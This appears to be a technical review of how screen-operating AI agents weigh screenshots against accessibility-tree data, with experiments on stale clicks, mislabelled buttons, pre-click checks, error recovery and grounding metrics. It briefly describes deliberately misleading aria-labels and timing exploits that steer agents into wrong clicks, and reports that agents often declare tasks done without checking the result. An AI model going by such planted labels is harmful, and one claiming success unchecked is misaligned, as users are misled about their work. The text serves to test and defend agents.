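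The target can also stay in place while its meaning changes. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) examines how an attacker could exploit the delay, and distinguishes changes to a page's layout, changes to its data and steps that expire. For example, a price may rise above the user's limit after the agent has checked it, or a one-time code may expire before the agent submits it. According to the paper, small changes also happen routinely without an attacker, because pages load in stages and include components from other companies.

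### How often the screen changes first

Su and colleagues measured these timing problems on 100 OSWorld tasks. With the standard procedure and two different models, about 17% of actions were stale, meaning that a change on the screen had made them invalid. Between 10% and 11% of observations came before the previous action had taken full effect, so the agent might see a half-drawn dialog. The usual remedy is a fixed pause after each action, but its length varies from 0 to 10 seconds across OSWorld's official agent scripts. If the pause is short, the agent risks seeing an incomplete screen, while a long pause wastes time and can make the agent miss messages that appear only briefly.

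The 17% figure probably overstates the number of wrong clicks. Su and colleagues calculated it from changes in the recorded picture. Their monitoring program, which compares the target before and after the delay, cancelled only 0.03 actions per task on OSWorld, so most of the changes were harmless or too subtle for it to detect. The risk was clearer on 49 web tasks with pages that change by themselves, where the target had changed in 15.9% of the actions aimed at a particular element when they turned off the check before each action. In one game, coloured squares rotated during the 5.8 seconds the model took to choose the cyan one, and the click would have hit an orange one.

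A log can reveal such errors only if it records, besides the click and its result, the time of each capture and of the click, the screenshot, the full structure and the shortened list that the model received. Liu and colleagues keep similar records to find out whether the target was missing from the observation, lost in filtering, ranked too low or operated in the wrong way. For the closed dialog, a screenshot from just before the click would be enough to identify the error, because it would show the document where the agent expected the file name field.

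## What agents do when the two disagree, and which checks help

When the screenshot and the structure disagree, models often give the structure's value even if they can read the right one on the screen. Whether this leads to a wrong click depends largely on how the agent selects controls. An agent that answers with a number from the list nearly always follows the faulty entry. An agent that answers with coordinates rarely does, but it misses its target more often overall. Checks before the click catch many of these errors, but they require extra model calls or block some correct clicks.

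### Changing one source at a time

Zhang and colleagues built a test of 735 items to find out which source a model follows. Each item is a multiple-choice question about one detail of a screen, such as the text on a control. The right answer is always what a person would see on the screen. A program scores the choice by comparing text, so no second model is needed to judge it.

In one item, a control on a web page shows the word "Reservations". The researchers replaced that word in the DOM with "Budget Truck", another text from the same page, and left the screenshot alone. They put the same question to each model under several conditions, including these:

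| Screenshot | Structure | What the answer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Reservations | Reservations | Whether the model can do the task at all |
| Reservations | None | Whether it can read the screen |
| None | Budget Truck | Whether it can read the structure |
| Reservations | Budget Truck | Which source it follows |

If a model answers "Reservations" in the first row and "Budget Truck" in the last, the edit to the DOM must have caused the change, because nothing else differs.

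The researchers edited 230 of the items in this way: 120 texts on web pages, 50 icons and switches on phones, and 60 toolbar elements in desktop software. Another 225 are unedited mismatches that their crawler found on 38 live websites. The rest come from phone screens: 250 entries that may have no counterpart on the screen, and 30 visible controls for comparison.

For item $i$, let $a_i$ be the value on the screen and $b_i$ the value in the structure. Let $p_i$ be the model's answer from the screenshot alone and $f_i$ its answer when it has both sources. The structure-following rate is the share of all $N$ items on which the model gives the structure's value:

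$$\text{SFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f_i = b_i].$$

The Perception-Fusion Gap counts only items that the model reads correctly from the screenshot alone:

$$\text{PFG} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[p_i = a_i \text{ and } f_i = b_i]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[p_i = a_i]}.$$

Suppose a model reads 90 of 100 items correctly from the pixels alone, but gives the structure's value for 45 of those 90 when it has both sources. The gap is 45/90, or 50%. If it also gives the structure's value for 7 of the 10 items it misread, the structure-following rate is (45 + 7)/100, or 52%. The gap leaves out those 7 because the model might have got them wrong anyway.

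Zhang and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 30 billion parameters and three OpenAI models that they queried in June 2026. They did not test the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, which may behave differently.

### Reading the screen and following the structure anyway

On the 120 edited web texts, every model read the screen well and still lost many of those answers to the structure:

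| Model | Right from the screenshot alone | Structure-following rate | Perception-Fusion Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 41% | 30% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 92% | 51% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93% | 55% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 90% | 61% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 72% | 69% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 85% | 77% | 71% |
| InternVL3-8B | 89% | 79% | 75% |

Two people who could see both the screenshot and the structure did the same task on 120 edited items, a third of which were web texts. They chose the structure's value on 3% of all items and 5% of the web texts. In most of their other errors, they declined to answer because the picture was too blurry to read.

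A model might pass the screenshot-only test by guessing from the rest of the page without reading the control. To rule this out, the researchers recalculated the gap for the open models using only items that a model could read from a tight crop of the control. The gap hardly changed, with the largest shift being from 71% to 77% for Qwen3-VL-30B.

The errors on web text seem to come from copying one value. When the researchers blanked out the conflicting words in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's input, 63% of its wrong answers changed to match the screen. Blanking out the same number of random words from the structure changed only 3% of them.

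GPT-5.4 was also easy to steer through the prompt. It followed the structure 55% of the time, but this fell to 24% when the screenshot came before the structure in the prompt, and to 10% when the prompt named the screenshot as the authoritative source. Shortening the structure or changing its format made almost no difference.

Ignoring the structure altogether would be a mistake, though. In another 180 items, the control was so blurred that two models got only 54% and 59% right, little better than guessing. A correct structure raised these scores to 95% and 100%. A model that could judge when the picture is legible would benefit from both sources, but these models followed the structure even when the picture was clear.

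Models did better when the conflict involved icons and switches on phones. Five of the seven followed the screen in 80% to 98% of those conflicts. The exceptions were GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest OpenAI model in the test, and OS-Atlas-7B, which its developers had trained on interface data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training a model to use structure also teaches it to trust it. That is plausible, but OS-Atlas is the only model in this comparison trained that way.

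### Outdated values and harmless labels

The edited conflicts are artificial, so the unedited ones are a better guide to what happens on real pages. Two annotators could confirm the visible value for 182 of the 225 website items. The table shows how often the four open models gave the structure's value:

| Model | aria-label differs from the text | Title differs from the text | Structure is outdated |
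|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2% | 3% | 38% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 2% | 8% | 45% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 2% | 1% | 76% |
| InternVL3-8B | 5% | 2% | 88% |

Labels and titles barely affected the answers, while outdated values did about as much harm as the artificial edits. An outdated share price can't be distinguished from a current one by its structure. However, the last column is based on only 42 items from 11 sites, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 75% for InternVL3-8B and as low as 25% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

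Entries with no counterpart on the screen also misled most models. On the 114 phone items where two people had confirmed that the element was absent, Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported it as visible 99% of the time, InternVL3-8B 94% and OS-Atlas-7B 75%. Qwen3-VL-30B did so only 19% of the time, although it was among the worst on web text. A larger or newer model can avoid one kind of error and still make the other, so a developer has to test for both.

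### One model, four ways to answer

A wrong answer about a screen does no harm until the agent acts on it. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested clicks, on phone screens from AndroidWorld and in MiniWoB++, a collection of small web tasks that run in a real browser. The agent had to click the control with a given label. It received the screenshot and a list with the text and centre of each element. To create a conflict, the researchers swapped the text of the target with that of another entry, without changing the picture or the positions. In the editor's dialog, the swapped list would look like this:

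```
- button "Cancel" [ref=e15]   the screen shows "Save" here
- button "Save" [ref=e16]     the screen shows "Cancel" here
```

An agent that follows the list answers "e16" and cancels. When three general open models chose by number from such a list, they picked the entry with the misleading text on 80% to 100% of the items. Without the swap, they were wrong on at most 5%. The researchers also carried out some of the taps on the phone emulator, and 25 of the 36 they could check opened the wrong page.

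They then kept the model and the screens the same and varied only the form of the answer. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 256 phone items per format:

| Form of the answer | Wrong without a conflict | Follows the swapped text | Wrong with a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 43% | 11% | 50% |
| Element identifier | 12% | 64% | 84% |
| Number in the list | 4% | 90% | 95% |
| Text label | 2% | 98% | 100% |

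Agents follow the list more often when the answer refers to it more directly. Part of this is probably mechanical, since a model that reads the screen perfectly would still answer "Save" in the last format, and a program that looks up "Save" in the swapped list would click Cancel. When the answer is a number, the model could in principle notice that the visible Save button is at e15's position, but it would have to match positions instead of reading labels.

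In a separate click test, GPT-5.4 clicked the wrong control for 65% of the items where it had given the structure's value and 26% of those where it had given the value on the screen. In all other cases it reported that it couldn't find the target. Reading the screen correctly therefore reduced wrong clicks, but the model never clicked the right control.

Coordinates protect the agent from swapped text, but this model was bad at giving them, with 43% errors when nothing was wrong. If a share $c$ of clicks involves such a conflict, coordinates and list numbers produce equally many errors when

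$$0.43(1-c) + 0.50c = 0.04(1-c) + 0.95c,$$

which gives $c \approx 0.46$. For this model, list numbers are the better choice unless nearly half of all clicks involve a conflict. A specialised pointing model moves the balance. UGround-7B made 23% errors on the phone items without a conflict and 36% with one, which lowers the break-even point to about 24%. On the web tasks, where UGround made only 5% to 6% errors either way, it is about 5%.

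Answering with coordinates also doesn't help if the model copies them from the structure. In another test, the researchers added an entry to the structure for an element that wasn't on the screen and asked the agent to act on it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B tried to do so 84% of the time even when it answered with coordinates, and OS-Atlas-7B tried every time. The structure gave a position for every entry, so a model could copy that position without finding anything in the screenshot. Some of these clicks may occur because most models tend not to decline impossible instructions. An agent that receives only the screenshot would at least have no invented position to copy.

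### Cancel in 25 of 25 runs

Zecchini (2026), in *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix*, reports a similar failure from tests by the web company Merj. The testers put misleading aria-labels on two buttons and told agents to save a document. One agent chose Cancel first in all 25 runs.

This seems to contradict the finding that differing aria-labels changed at most 5% of answers, but the two tests differ in the labels, the task and probably the information the agent used.

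Most of the labels Zhang and colleagues found on live sites describe the same control in different words, so following them does little harm, but Merj's labels were deliberately wrong. The models in the first test also had to report the text on the screen, and a button's DOM normally contains both that text and the label. For example, `<button aria-label="Save">Cancel</button>` contains both words, while its entry in the accessibility tree gives only "Save".

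Some browser agents do use such names. *OpenAI, ARIA, and SEO* (Roselli, 2025) quotes OpenAI telling website owners that its ChatGPT Atlas browser uses ARIA tags, which include these labels, to interpret interactive elements. web.dev's *Build agent-friendly websites* says that modern agents take a list of interactive elements from the DOM and the accessibility tree, then compare it with the rendered page. If Merj's agent chose its target from the list and used the rendered page only for layout, its result is what we would expect given the swapped-text experiment.

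Repeating one test 25 times shows that this agent's choice was stable on this page, but the result may not apply to other agents or pages. Zecchini also warns that the results depend on the model version, so an agent may now pass a test it failed in December, and a new model may fail in a new way.

### Four remedies and what they cost

Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of handling a conflict on the same click tasks. Suppose the agent has chosen e16 from the swapped list above:

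1. With no defence, the program clicks e16.
2. With an instruction to trust the pixels, the prompt tells the model that the screenshot takes priority. The program then clicks whatever the model chooses.
3. With a check that refuses, the program cuts the area of e16 out of the screenshot and asks the model whether it shows "Save". It shows "Cancel", so the program doesn't click.
4. With a check that searches again, the program makes the same crop. When the check fails, it goes through the other elements until it finds one whose picture shows "Save", and clicks e15.

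The third remedy follows *Hallucination as Exploit* (2026), in which a program allows an action only if separate evidence confirms every condition for it. The model's statements don't count as evidence.

The table shows the results for four open models on the web tasks. An error means that the agent didn't click the right control, whether it clicked another one or refused:

| Remedy | Follows swapped text | Errors with swapped text | Follows an entry missing from the screen | Extra model calls per click |
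|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93–98% | 96–100% | 69–95% | 0 |
| Instruction to trust the pixels | 92–97% | 95–100% | 63–95% | 0 |
| Check that refuses | 22–38% | 96–100% | 0% | 1 |
| Check that searches again | 28–43% | 56–75% | 3–7% | 1.8–2.0 |

The instruction is easy to add but had almost no effect here, although a similar one worked well when GPT-5.4 only had to answer questions. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the list numbers, which force the model to return to the faulty source. But the two results come from different models, so GPT-5.4 might also follow the instruction better than this model when it has to click.

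The check that refuses clicks prevents most wrong ones, but it doesn't help the agent complete more tasks. It also stops clicks that would have been right. When there was no conflict, it raised the error rate on the web tasks from about 1% to between 6% and 10%, and on phone screens to as much as 48%. If 10 of 1,000 web clicks involved swapped text, the check would prevent six to eight wrong clicks and stop roughly 50 to 90 correct ones. That can be worthwhile before a payment or a deletion, where a mistake does much more harm than a needless question to the user, but hardly before every click.

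Only the check that searches again reduced both wrong clicks and overall errors. When there was no conflict, the error rate stayed within four points of the original. But the agent still failed on more than half of the items with swapped text. On the crowded phone screens, it failed on 68% to 94% of them and needed 3.3 to 5.5 extra calls per click. This check also uses the positions in the list to make its crops, so it can't repair a list whose positions are wrong.

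A model can also check its own clicks without structural data, as in *GUI-Lens*. Removing these checks lowered MiniMax-M3's accuracy on 300 targets from 47.7% to 42.7%. The sources never conflicted in these tests, so the results show only how well the checks catch imprecise or mistaken clicks.

Some checks don't need a model. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) traces many errors to the tools between the model and the screen. One desktop agent, Clevrr-Computer, always reports a screen of 1920 × 1080 pixels, whatever the real size. Another, UI-TARS-desktop, shows the model a target in the screenshot but doesn't indicate which window would receive the click. The paper recommends that tools compare their information with the live interface before passing it on.

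In the text editor example, the program could check just before clicking that the chosen entry still exists, has a visible area and is the topmost object at the click position. This would prevent a click on the toolbar's Save button while the dialog covers it. It would not detect the swapped labels, because both buttons exist and nothing covers them.

### Checking the result of a click

An agent can also check for errors after it clicks. The program must first confirm that it delivered the click. The tools in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) send mouse and keyboard input only if they can bring the target window to the front, and otherwise report a failure. After a successful action, they wait 0.8 seconds, take a screenshot of the window and return it with the result, so the model doesn't need another turn to request one. A reported success means only that the program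 carried out the action, so the model still has to check the screenshot to see whether the action had the intended effect.

Anthropic suggests a similar saving when Claude returns several actions at once. If the last action isn't a screenshot, the developer's program can attach a screenshot to the final result. When an action fails, the program should mark every later action as not executed, so that Claude can plan the remaining steps. If a person has to approve consequential actions, the program must ask before each one, because a batch can complete a whole purchase within a single turn.

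A yes-or-no check is often too crude for judging the result of a step. *EchoPath* (2026) has a model compare screenshots from before and after each step and classify the step as succeeded, progressed, pending or blocked. If clicking the Save icon opens a dialog, the step has progressed, since the document isn't saved yet. An unchanged screen or an error message means the step is blocked. When a step requires exact text, *EchoPath* instructs the model not to accept it just because the requested words are visible, since there may be extra characters next to them or a sign that the document has unsaved changes.

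*AppAgent-Claw* (2026), a system that records and replays work on a screen, uses a less demanding test, checking whether the target of the next step has appeared. After a click on the Save icon, for example, it would look for the file name field. Before typing text, the system reads the field. After typing, it checks the field every 0.2 seconds for the expected content, for up to two seconds by default.

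A check has to distinguish the intended result from the likely mistakes. Clicking Cancel closes the dialog just as clicking Save does, so checking that the dialog has closed would miss the error in Merj's test. Looking for the new file, or its name in the editor's title bar, would reveal it. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) found that agents often skip this step and declare success after a plausible series of clicks, without checking that the software has saved the change or exported the file.

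A check for the intended result can also miss unwanted ones. An agent may order the right product but also add another to the cart. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends a separate review of the whole run for such side effects, because nobody can list them all in advance.

If the result is still unclear, clicking again is risky. *Work Agents* (2026) advises agents to inspect the current state before retrying, especially when repeating the action would have a further effect. For example, clicking Send again may deliver the message twice, whereas clicking Save again usually does no harm.

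### Recovering from a wrong click

Discovering an error helps only if the agent can still repair it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with three open models on 62 short web tasks each. They swapped the text in the list at the first step and gave the models correct information from then on. The models recovered from a wrong first click in 41% to 63% of cases when the task normally took one click, but in at most 3% when it took two or more. In some of these tasks the first wrong click probably makes recovery impossible, so the failures may be only partly due to the models.

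Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, measured recovery on desktop tasks. They collected failed runs, identified the action that caused each failure, and had an agent take over either right after that action or up to five steps later. Their 1,216 test cases cover 11 types of error. A model judged from the agent's output whether it had noticed the mistake:

| Agent | Completes the task from right after the error | From five steps later | Notices the error |
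|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 11.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.1 with JEDI-7B as grounder | 55.8% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 55.1% | 33.5% | 65.4% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 39.6% | 23.3% | 38.0% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 28.7% | 10.4% | 5.9% |

Every agent in the table did much worse after five more steps, which is a good reason to check early. GPT-5.1 detected errors about equally often with and without the grounder JEDI-7B, but it completed more than twice as many tasks with it. Without a grounder, it apparently often detected an error but still couldn't click the control it needed. Planning errors were harder to repair than misplaced clicks.

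Agents also rarely undo their mistakes unless told to. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) took successful runs, pushed the agent off course at one step, and tested whether it could return to the earlier state. A recovery counted only if the screen matched the earlier one and replaying the rest of the original run still completed the task. The replay also reveals changes that a screenshot doesn't show, such as an altered settings file.

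Even Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 seldom returned to the earlier state on their own. EvoCUA-32B, an open model trained for computer use, did so less than 1% of the time on average. When the models received a separate instruction to go back and a picture of the earlier screen, the recovery rate rose by an average of 17.86 percentage points. The general models improved most. Bang and colleagues suspect that training on runs that only move forward weakens the ability to go back.

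Adding this kind of recovery to complete OSWorld tasks had mixed effects:

| Model | Tasks completed without recovery | With recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8% | 41.6% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.9% | 51.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.3% | 15.7% |

These are averages of only two runs, and most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The losses are still plausible, because an incomplete recovery can cause a new error. In one case, the agent had to select some text and then click an alignment button. After the attempted recovery, the mouse pointer happened to be over that button, so the agent clicked it without selecting the text.

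Restoring the exact state from just before the error works better. Bang and colleagues did this on OSWorld tasks that EvoCUA-32B had failed, then let the model try again. With only a few attempts allowed, it completed more tasks this way than by starting over. A developer whose agent runs on a virtual machine could save a copy of the machine before each risky step and return to it when a check fails. Restoring the copy can't undo a message the agent has already sent, so clicks like that need to be checked beforehand.

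## Choosing between pixels, structure and both

A developer has to decide what input to give the model (a screenshot, structural data such as the accessibility tree, or both) and how the model should specify its target (by coordinates or by identifier). These are separate decisions, because a model that receives the accessibility tree can still output coordinates. The right choice depends mostly on how accurately the model can point to controls in a screenshot and how well the application describes them. The strongest models now gain little from structural data on ordinary desktop tasks, while weaker ones can more than double their scores with it.

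### Four inputs on the first OSWorld tasks

In 2024, Xie and colleagues compared four kinds of input on OSWorld's 369 tasks:

- **Tree:** The model received a table with each element's tag, name, text, position and size, and returned coordinates.
- **Screenshot:** The model received the picture at 1920 × 1080 pixels and returned coordinates.
- **Both:** The model received the picture and the table, and returned coordinates.
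- **Numbered marks:** The model received a marked screenshot with a matching text list, and returned a number.

Each agent had 15 steps per task. These are the shares of tasks completed:

| Model | Tree | Screenshot | Both | Numbered marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (GPT-4V for pictures) | 12.24% | 5.26% | 12.17% | 11.77% |
| GPT-4o | 11.36% | 5.03% | 11.21% | 4.59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.81% | 5.40% | 5.10% | 7.79% |
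| Gemini Pro (Vision version for pictures) | 2.37% | 5.80% | 3.48% | 1.06% |
| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | 2.42% | 4.41% | 6.72% |

One percentage point is fewer than four tasks, so many of these differences mean little. One clear pattern is that the OpenAI models scored more than twice as high with both the screenshot and the tree as with the screenshot alone, but no higher than with the tree alone. Most of GPT-4V's improvement from adding the tree came from everyday programs (Chrome, the media player VLC and the email program Thunderbird), where its score rose from 7.58% to 24.50%. On tasks that involved several applications, its score fell from 6.04% to 4.64%.

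Xie and colleagues suspect that numbered marks did badly because desktop screens contain so many elements. In a spreadsheet, for example, every cell can get a box. Some tasks also require a precise point that doesn't have its own box, such as a position in the middle of a word.

Despite the low scores, they expected screenshots alone to be the best input in the long run, for much the same reasons that led Cheng and colleagues to build SeeClick. They note that even a tree's lowest-level entries can take up tens of thousands of tokens.

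Some newer open models still do better with structure than with screenshots. Takeshita and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-32B completed 7.0% of OSWorld tasks with screenshots, less than half its score with the full accessibility list. In the code editor VS Code, the list raised the number of completed tasks from one to seven (4.3% to 30.4%). It made no difference on tasks across several applications or in the spreadsheet program, where the model failed every task with either input.

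The flight-booking page with the privacy notice shows why a model might need both pixels and structure. The ordinary list did not show that the notice covered the form. When given the screenshot, the model recognised the notice but clicked in the wrong places.

### Seven models with and without the tree

Greptile, a company that sells AI code review, repeated the comparison in November 2026 to decide how its own software-testing agent, TREX, should view the screen. SK (2026), in *How Should an LLM See a Computer?*, describes three set-ups, each building on the one before:

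1. The model receives screenshots and clicks by coordinates.
2. It also receives the accessibility tree, but still clicks by coordinates.
3. It can also click an element by giving its identifier.

The company ran seven OpenAI models on the same 172 OSWorld tasks, with one attempt per task, up to 50 steps and low reasoning effort. With screenshots alone, they scored:

| Model | Released | Score with screenshots alone |
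|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 10.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | March 2026 | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 67.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | September 2026 | 59.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 2026 | 83.8% |

The tree and identifier clicks more than doubled the weaker models' scores but barely changed those of the strongest. This makes sense because the tree gives a model positions to copy, and identifiers remove the need to write positions at all. GPT-6.1 Sol hardly needs this help, since it hit 96% of the small targets in the sample used to test GUI-Lens. Most of its remaining failures on OSWorld are therefore probably errors of planning or knowledge, which a list of controls does little to correct.

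Doubling GPT-4.1's score of 5.4% gives 10.8%, which is still low. Moving from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, released four months later, more than quadrupled the score without any tree. A developer who can afford a stronger model should probably try one before building a pipeline for structure. The tree is much more valuable to a developer who needs a small model because of cost or privacy.

The experiment comes from a vendor's blog and covers only one company's models in one agent. With a single attempt at each of 172 tasks, a score near 84% has a margin of error of five or six points, so there could have been a small gain or loss even though the score "barely moved". GPT-6.1 Sol also had at most 16 points left to gain. SK cites OpenAI's figure of 71.4% for the same model at maximum reasoning effort on OSWorld 2.0, a much harder test, so structure would have more room to help there.

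A low score with screenshots can also come from an unsuitable coordinate format, as with GPT-6 Luna in the GUI-Lens tests. A developer should rule this out before concluding that a model needs the tree.

Scores from 2024 and 2026 aren't directly comparable. GPT-4o scored 5.03% with screenshots in the original comparison and 10.5% in Greptile's, but Greptile allowed more than three times as many steps and used fewer than half the tasks. The tasks have also changed. XLANG, the group behind OSWorld, revised the test in 2025 to address more than 300 pieces of feedback. The research organisation Epoch AI found that this revision affected most task instructions, and that about 10% have changed since.

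Other results confirm that strong models can work without structure. In August, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% without the accessibility tree. The best agent of any type scored 90.2%.

New tests differ in what they show agents. *OS-Omni* (2026), which covers several operating systems, uses only screenshots in its main experiments because they are available everywhere. *DSAgentBench* (2026), a test of data-science work, uses screenshots with the accessibility tree and reports that the combination makes grounding more precise. Its agents read the tree through AT-SPI, the Linux accessibility interface, so it avoids differences between platforms.

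### Accessibility first, then text, then vision

A developer doesn't have to choose one source for the whole application. TACTILE, the set of macOS tools by Liu and colleagues, chooses for each control. It prefers accessibility data, falls back on text that OCR recognises in the picture, and leaves the rest to the model's vision. One step works like this:

1. The program collects elements from the accessibility tree and lines of text from OCR, and can add regions of the screenshot.
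2. It merges items that appear to describe the same target. If OCR reads "Save" inside the bounds of a button, the text strengthens that button's label. Text inside a canvas remains a separate candidate with only a position.
3. It ranks the candidates by properties such as whether they are visible and enabled, how good their names are, which actions they support and how well their text fits the task.
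4. The model chooses a candidate, and each one carries a note of the source it came from.
5. The program uses a native command such as "press" if the candidate supports one. Otherwise it can click the centre of the recognised text or a point that the model finds in the picture.
6. The program reads the screen again to check the result.

In the text editor's dialog, the tree and OCR would both supply "Save" for the same button. The floppy-disk icon in the toolbar has no text, so if it also has no name in the tree, the model has to recognize it from the pixels.

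With these tools, OpenAI's agent Codex completed 50.0% of a set of macOS tasks, up from 41.1%. Its success rate rose from 45.2% to 55.3% on tasks where the important controls had useful accessibility data, and from 27.8% to 33.3% where that data was poor. The last gain is less certain because the percentages match 10 and 12 successes out of 36 tasks, a difference of only two.

Liu and colleagues also tested four agents on 96 tasks:

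| Agent | Without TACTILE | Best of three settings |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 38.54% | 50.00% |
| Claude Code | 33.33% | 43.75% |
| OpenCode | 33.33% | 40.62% |
| Goose | 41.67% | 43.75% |

The right-hand column is an upper bound. It counts a task as completed if the agent succeeded in any of three settings, one without the tools and two with them, so it can't fall below the baseline and can rise through luck alone. Even if the tools did nothing, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a task would succeed at least once in three independent attempts 87.5% of the time ($1 - 0.5^3$). In real use, an agent runs in one setting, chosen before the results are in. Even by this count, Goose gained only two tasks.

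Putting accessibility data first also means that wrong names can mislead the agent. For the Cancel button whose developer copied the label "Save" into its code, the tree gives "Save" while OCR reads "Cancel" in the same place. The merging step brings both labels together, but Liu and colleagues list stronger checks for such contradictions as future work. A developer could add a rule that sends the model a crop of the button whenever its name and visible text differ, but harmless differences in wording would also trigger some unnecessary model calls.

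### Coverage, tokens and delay

Web pages usually have a DOM, but their controls may not have good names. *The web is being made accessible for AI, not people* (Holwerda, 2026) quotes an article citing a 2026 study that found accessibility flaws on over 95% of the top million pages. One flaw is enough for a page to count, so the figure doesn't measure how many pages are unusable for an agent. A developer needs to know whether the controls used in a task have names.

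The coverage of accessibility data can also vary within one application. In the video editor CapCut, Liu and colleagues found useful data for menus, dialogs and text fields, but the timeline, the previews and the handles for trimming a clip required vision. In the messaging app WeChat, some standard controls had useful data, while conversations and profile cards often needed OCR or vision. In either program, using only pixels or only structure would be wrong for part of the interface.

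Screenshots can use fewer tokens than text. *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, reports 4,000 to 6,000 tokens per step for text-based agents and 1,196 for Aguvis, which uses only screenshots. The Aguvis figure matches the 46 × 26 grid of visual tokens that Qwen2.5-VL uses for a 1280 × 720 screenshot. The same model would use about 10,500 tokens for a 4K screenshot at full resolution, so the saving disappears when small controls require a large screenshot. Filtered lists can also be short. Those compressed by Takeshita and colleagues averaged about 3,500 tokens or fewer in every application they tested.

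Sending both a screenshot and the interface structure uses roughly as many tokens as the two combined. If the agent also keeps old observations in its prompt, token use grows with every step. To use fewer tokens, the agent can send one source by default and request the other when the target is missing or a check fails.

Reading an accessibility tree takes time, and *MCP-Driven Accessibility Tree Standardization for AI-Powered Screen Reader Agents* (2026) treats this delay as a real drawback. In a recorded task in the video-call program Zoom, TACTILE took between 0.24 and 0.85 seconds per reading, and the tree grew to 468 elements when a date picker was open. These readings are short compared with the average of about 6.5 seconds between observation and action on OSWorld. Ignoring the time to process the extra tokens, reading the tree makes up for its delay if it saves one step in every 27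 at the fastest reading speed, or one in every 8 at the slowest.

Running the model usually takes longer than capturing the screen's pixels or structure. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) found that model calls for planning and reflection caused most of the delay, and that late steps in a task could take three times as long as early ones. Even the best agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. Avoiding a wrong click therefore saves more time than making the capture slightly faster.

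Searching the picture also takes time. One method in the survey, which first proposes regions to examine, takes about 5.6 seconds per target and up to twice as long as direct pointing. The survey found no comparable figures for many other methods, including numbered marks, so developers have to time them on their own screens.

### When structure is worth its risks

Structure can lower accuracy as well as raise it, because a model that answers with a list number is much more likely to follow a false entry than one that answers with coordinates. That risk is usually worth taking for a model that points poorly, since the model would miss far more controls without the list. A model that points well may gain little accuracy from the list on ordinary tasks and still make errors because of outdated or wrong entries.

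Identifiers are still useful to a strong model. They let the program check a button's name before a payment, group several actions and use native commands on controls outside the visible area. A developer can keep these advantages by letting the model click by either identifier or coordinates. The model could use identifiers for ordinary form fields and coordinates for anything that the list of controls leaves out or appears to describe wrongly.

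Products differ in the same way. Search Engine Journal's *The Accessibility Tree Is How AI Agents Read Your Site* contrasts Playwright's tool for language models, which uses the tree, with OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, which relies mainly on vision. According to SK, Claude Code and Codex can both supply a screenshot and a tree, and click by position or by element. The documentation for gptme, an open-source agent, recommends the tree for web pages in *How to Automate GUIs with Computer Use* because it is faster, cheaper and more reliable when a page has a usable DOM.

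A developer can test whether structure helps a particular model by running the same tasks with and without it and comparing the results task by task. Suppose that, of 200 tasks, the agent completes 12 only with the tree and 4 only without it. The agent then completes eight more tasks with the tree, a gain of four percentage points. If the tree made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about 8% of the time, so the developer should repeat the test before accepting the extra cost. The tasks should include some pages with missing or wrong labels, because testing only well-built pages would overstate how reliable structure is.

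The starting points below assume a model that can point reasonably well. With a weaker model, structure deserves priority wherever it exists.

| Situation | What the model should see | How it should name the target | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-labelled web form | A filtered accessibility tree, plus a screenshot before submission | Identifier, with several fields in one call | Read the fields back after typing. Compare the submit button's name with its visible text. |
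| Canvas editor | A screenshot for the canvas, and the tree for menus and dialogs | Coordinates on the canvas, identifiers elsewhere | Zoom in on small handles. Don't let the program click the centre of the canvas's single entry. |
| Remote desktop | A screenshot at the highest useful resolution, without the local tree | Coordinates, or keyboard shortcuts where they exist | Test the conversion of coordinates with a few known points. If the agent's program can run on the remote computer, it may be able to read the tree there. |
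| Fast-changing page | A new screenshot for values such as prices, and a new tree for controls | Identifier, with the program looking up the position at the moment of the click | Check just before the click that the target still exists and shows the same text. If its meaning has changed, ask the model again. |

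## Measuring grounding accuracy

Researchers usually test a grounder on a set of screenshots, each paired with an instruction and a box around the right control. Point-in-box accuracy is the share of instructions for which the predicted click falls inside the box. This test is easy to set up because it needs no running software, but it covers only single clicks on static screenshots, so an agent whose grounder scores well can still fail most of its tasks.

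### What counts as a hit

For $N$ test items, let $B_i$ be the correct box for item $i$ and $(x_i, y_i)$ the predicted point. Accuracy is

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[(x_i, y_i) \in B_i].$$

If a model returns a box, the test uses the box's centre, as in *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025). *GroundCascade* (Phoulady and Phoulady, 2026) counts an answer without valid coordinates as a miss.

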